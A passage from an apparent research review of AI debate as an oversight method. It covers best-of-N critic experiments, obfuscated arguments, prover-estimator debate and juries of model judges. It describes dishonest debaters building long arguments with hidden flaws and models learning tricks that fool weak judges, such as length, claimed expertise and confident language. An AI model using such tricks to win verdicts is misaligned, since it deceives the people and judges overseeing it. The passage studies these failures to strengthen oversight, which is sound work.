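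In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effects of training without training a model. For each of 28 questions from programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pairing of a solution with one of its criticisms. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted its highest-scoring solution from a random sample of up to 20, and did the same for the critic.

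When the solver chose the answer the judge rated highest, accuracy fell on programming and formal mathematics but rose by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced or eliminated the losses in accuracy. Letting the critic choose its most effective criticism made almost no further difference.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary experiments, in which critics that were not trained were no better than no critic. One possible reason is that a solver in training can learn tricks that work on a fixed critic, as it does with a fixed judge. Picking from 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the critic, and the solver can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. Picking also can't produce critics like the ones that won by writing at length, because the critic can only choose from what an untrained model would write. Gould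 and colleagues tested too few questions to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

All of these experiments assume that a critic can find a flaw if there is one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that the dishonest side could often prevent this by building a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

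Factoring gives a simple example. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, even when finding its factors is practically impossible. A dishonest debater arguing that the number is prime can pick some value X and claim that the number has no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. If she picks one to challenge, her opponent splits it in two again. In the earlier debate about counting primes, by contrast, Bob could always tell which half was wrong.

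Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. Their physics examples were more troubling because they looked like honest arguments. The dishonest debater builds one by repeatedly adding plausible subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough steps, some of the subclaims are false, and together they can support almost anything.

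Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't simply distrust long arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. A judge would have to be far more than 99% sure of each step to accept the conclusion. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

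### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims.
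3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover gains or loses reward depending on whether the new probabilities bear out what it said about the earlier one.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the original claim, because one of the subclaims must be false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover does this again, the next error is at most about one point, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

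Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. But an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ.

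In their example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If the discredited studies are picked at random, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study is enough to change the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps is much more fragile. A 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make it fail, so ρ is 100.

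The guaranteed reward for honesty is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split, so it shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three splits, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100, which would be hard to detect in training.

The proof also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim, that the final human verdict is right, and that training leads both sides to nearly optimal strategies. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem in 2026 because an earlier definition of stability was faulty.

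The first attempt to train models this way failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, and argue that the models' size was not the only problem. But a model this small may be unable to break an argument into sensible parts or judge its own uncertainty, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

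### From mathematics to disputed questions

A mathematics problem has a definite answer, which gives a correct solver an advantage. Kenton and colleagues expect that without such an answer, judges will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. The judges of philosophical objections discussed earlier sometimes rated bad objections highly, even though nobody had optimised those objections to fool them. Training a model against such a judge would probably produce more of these objections, because they would earn high rewards.

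Prover-estimator debate may not help much either, because philosophical arguments often depend on several contested premises all being true, which tends to make them unstable. The final human verdict is also less dependable for such arguments. Even the experts who rated objections for Cooper and colleagues never resolved a few of their disagreements.

Disputed questions may be easier to judge in one respect. The judge in the DeepMind experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was not. When a critic exposed a bad step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was correct. A judge of philosophical arguments could mark the argument down for the bad step without deciding whether its conclusion is true.

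Measuring success would be harder. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models against a small judge, then treating the verdicts of a much stronger judge, not used in training, as the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small judge but miss any that fool both, so it would be worth having experts rate a sample of the arguments from before and after training.

### Juries of different judges

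Another proposal is to replace the single judge with a jury. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors.

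Model judges are much closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated that errors among jurors that were copies of one model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on one benchmark. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

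Carro and colleagues tested juries of models on their debates about little-known technologies. Increasing the jury from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement. Discussion helped diverse panels but harmed panels of identical judges, where judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The judges on the diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

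These results are discouraging for juries as a way to make verdicts more accurate, but Voudouris and colleagues argue that in training, accuracy on ordinary cases matters less than the worst cases a debater could create. Suppose one juror is swayed by long criticism, another by claims of expertise and a third by confident language. Each trick wins at most one of the three votes, so it brings less reward than it would from a single judge who always fell for it. A model in training could still learn to combine all three in one text. Researchers could measure how much protection a jury gives by repeating the DeepMind experiment with the eight votes divided among different models.
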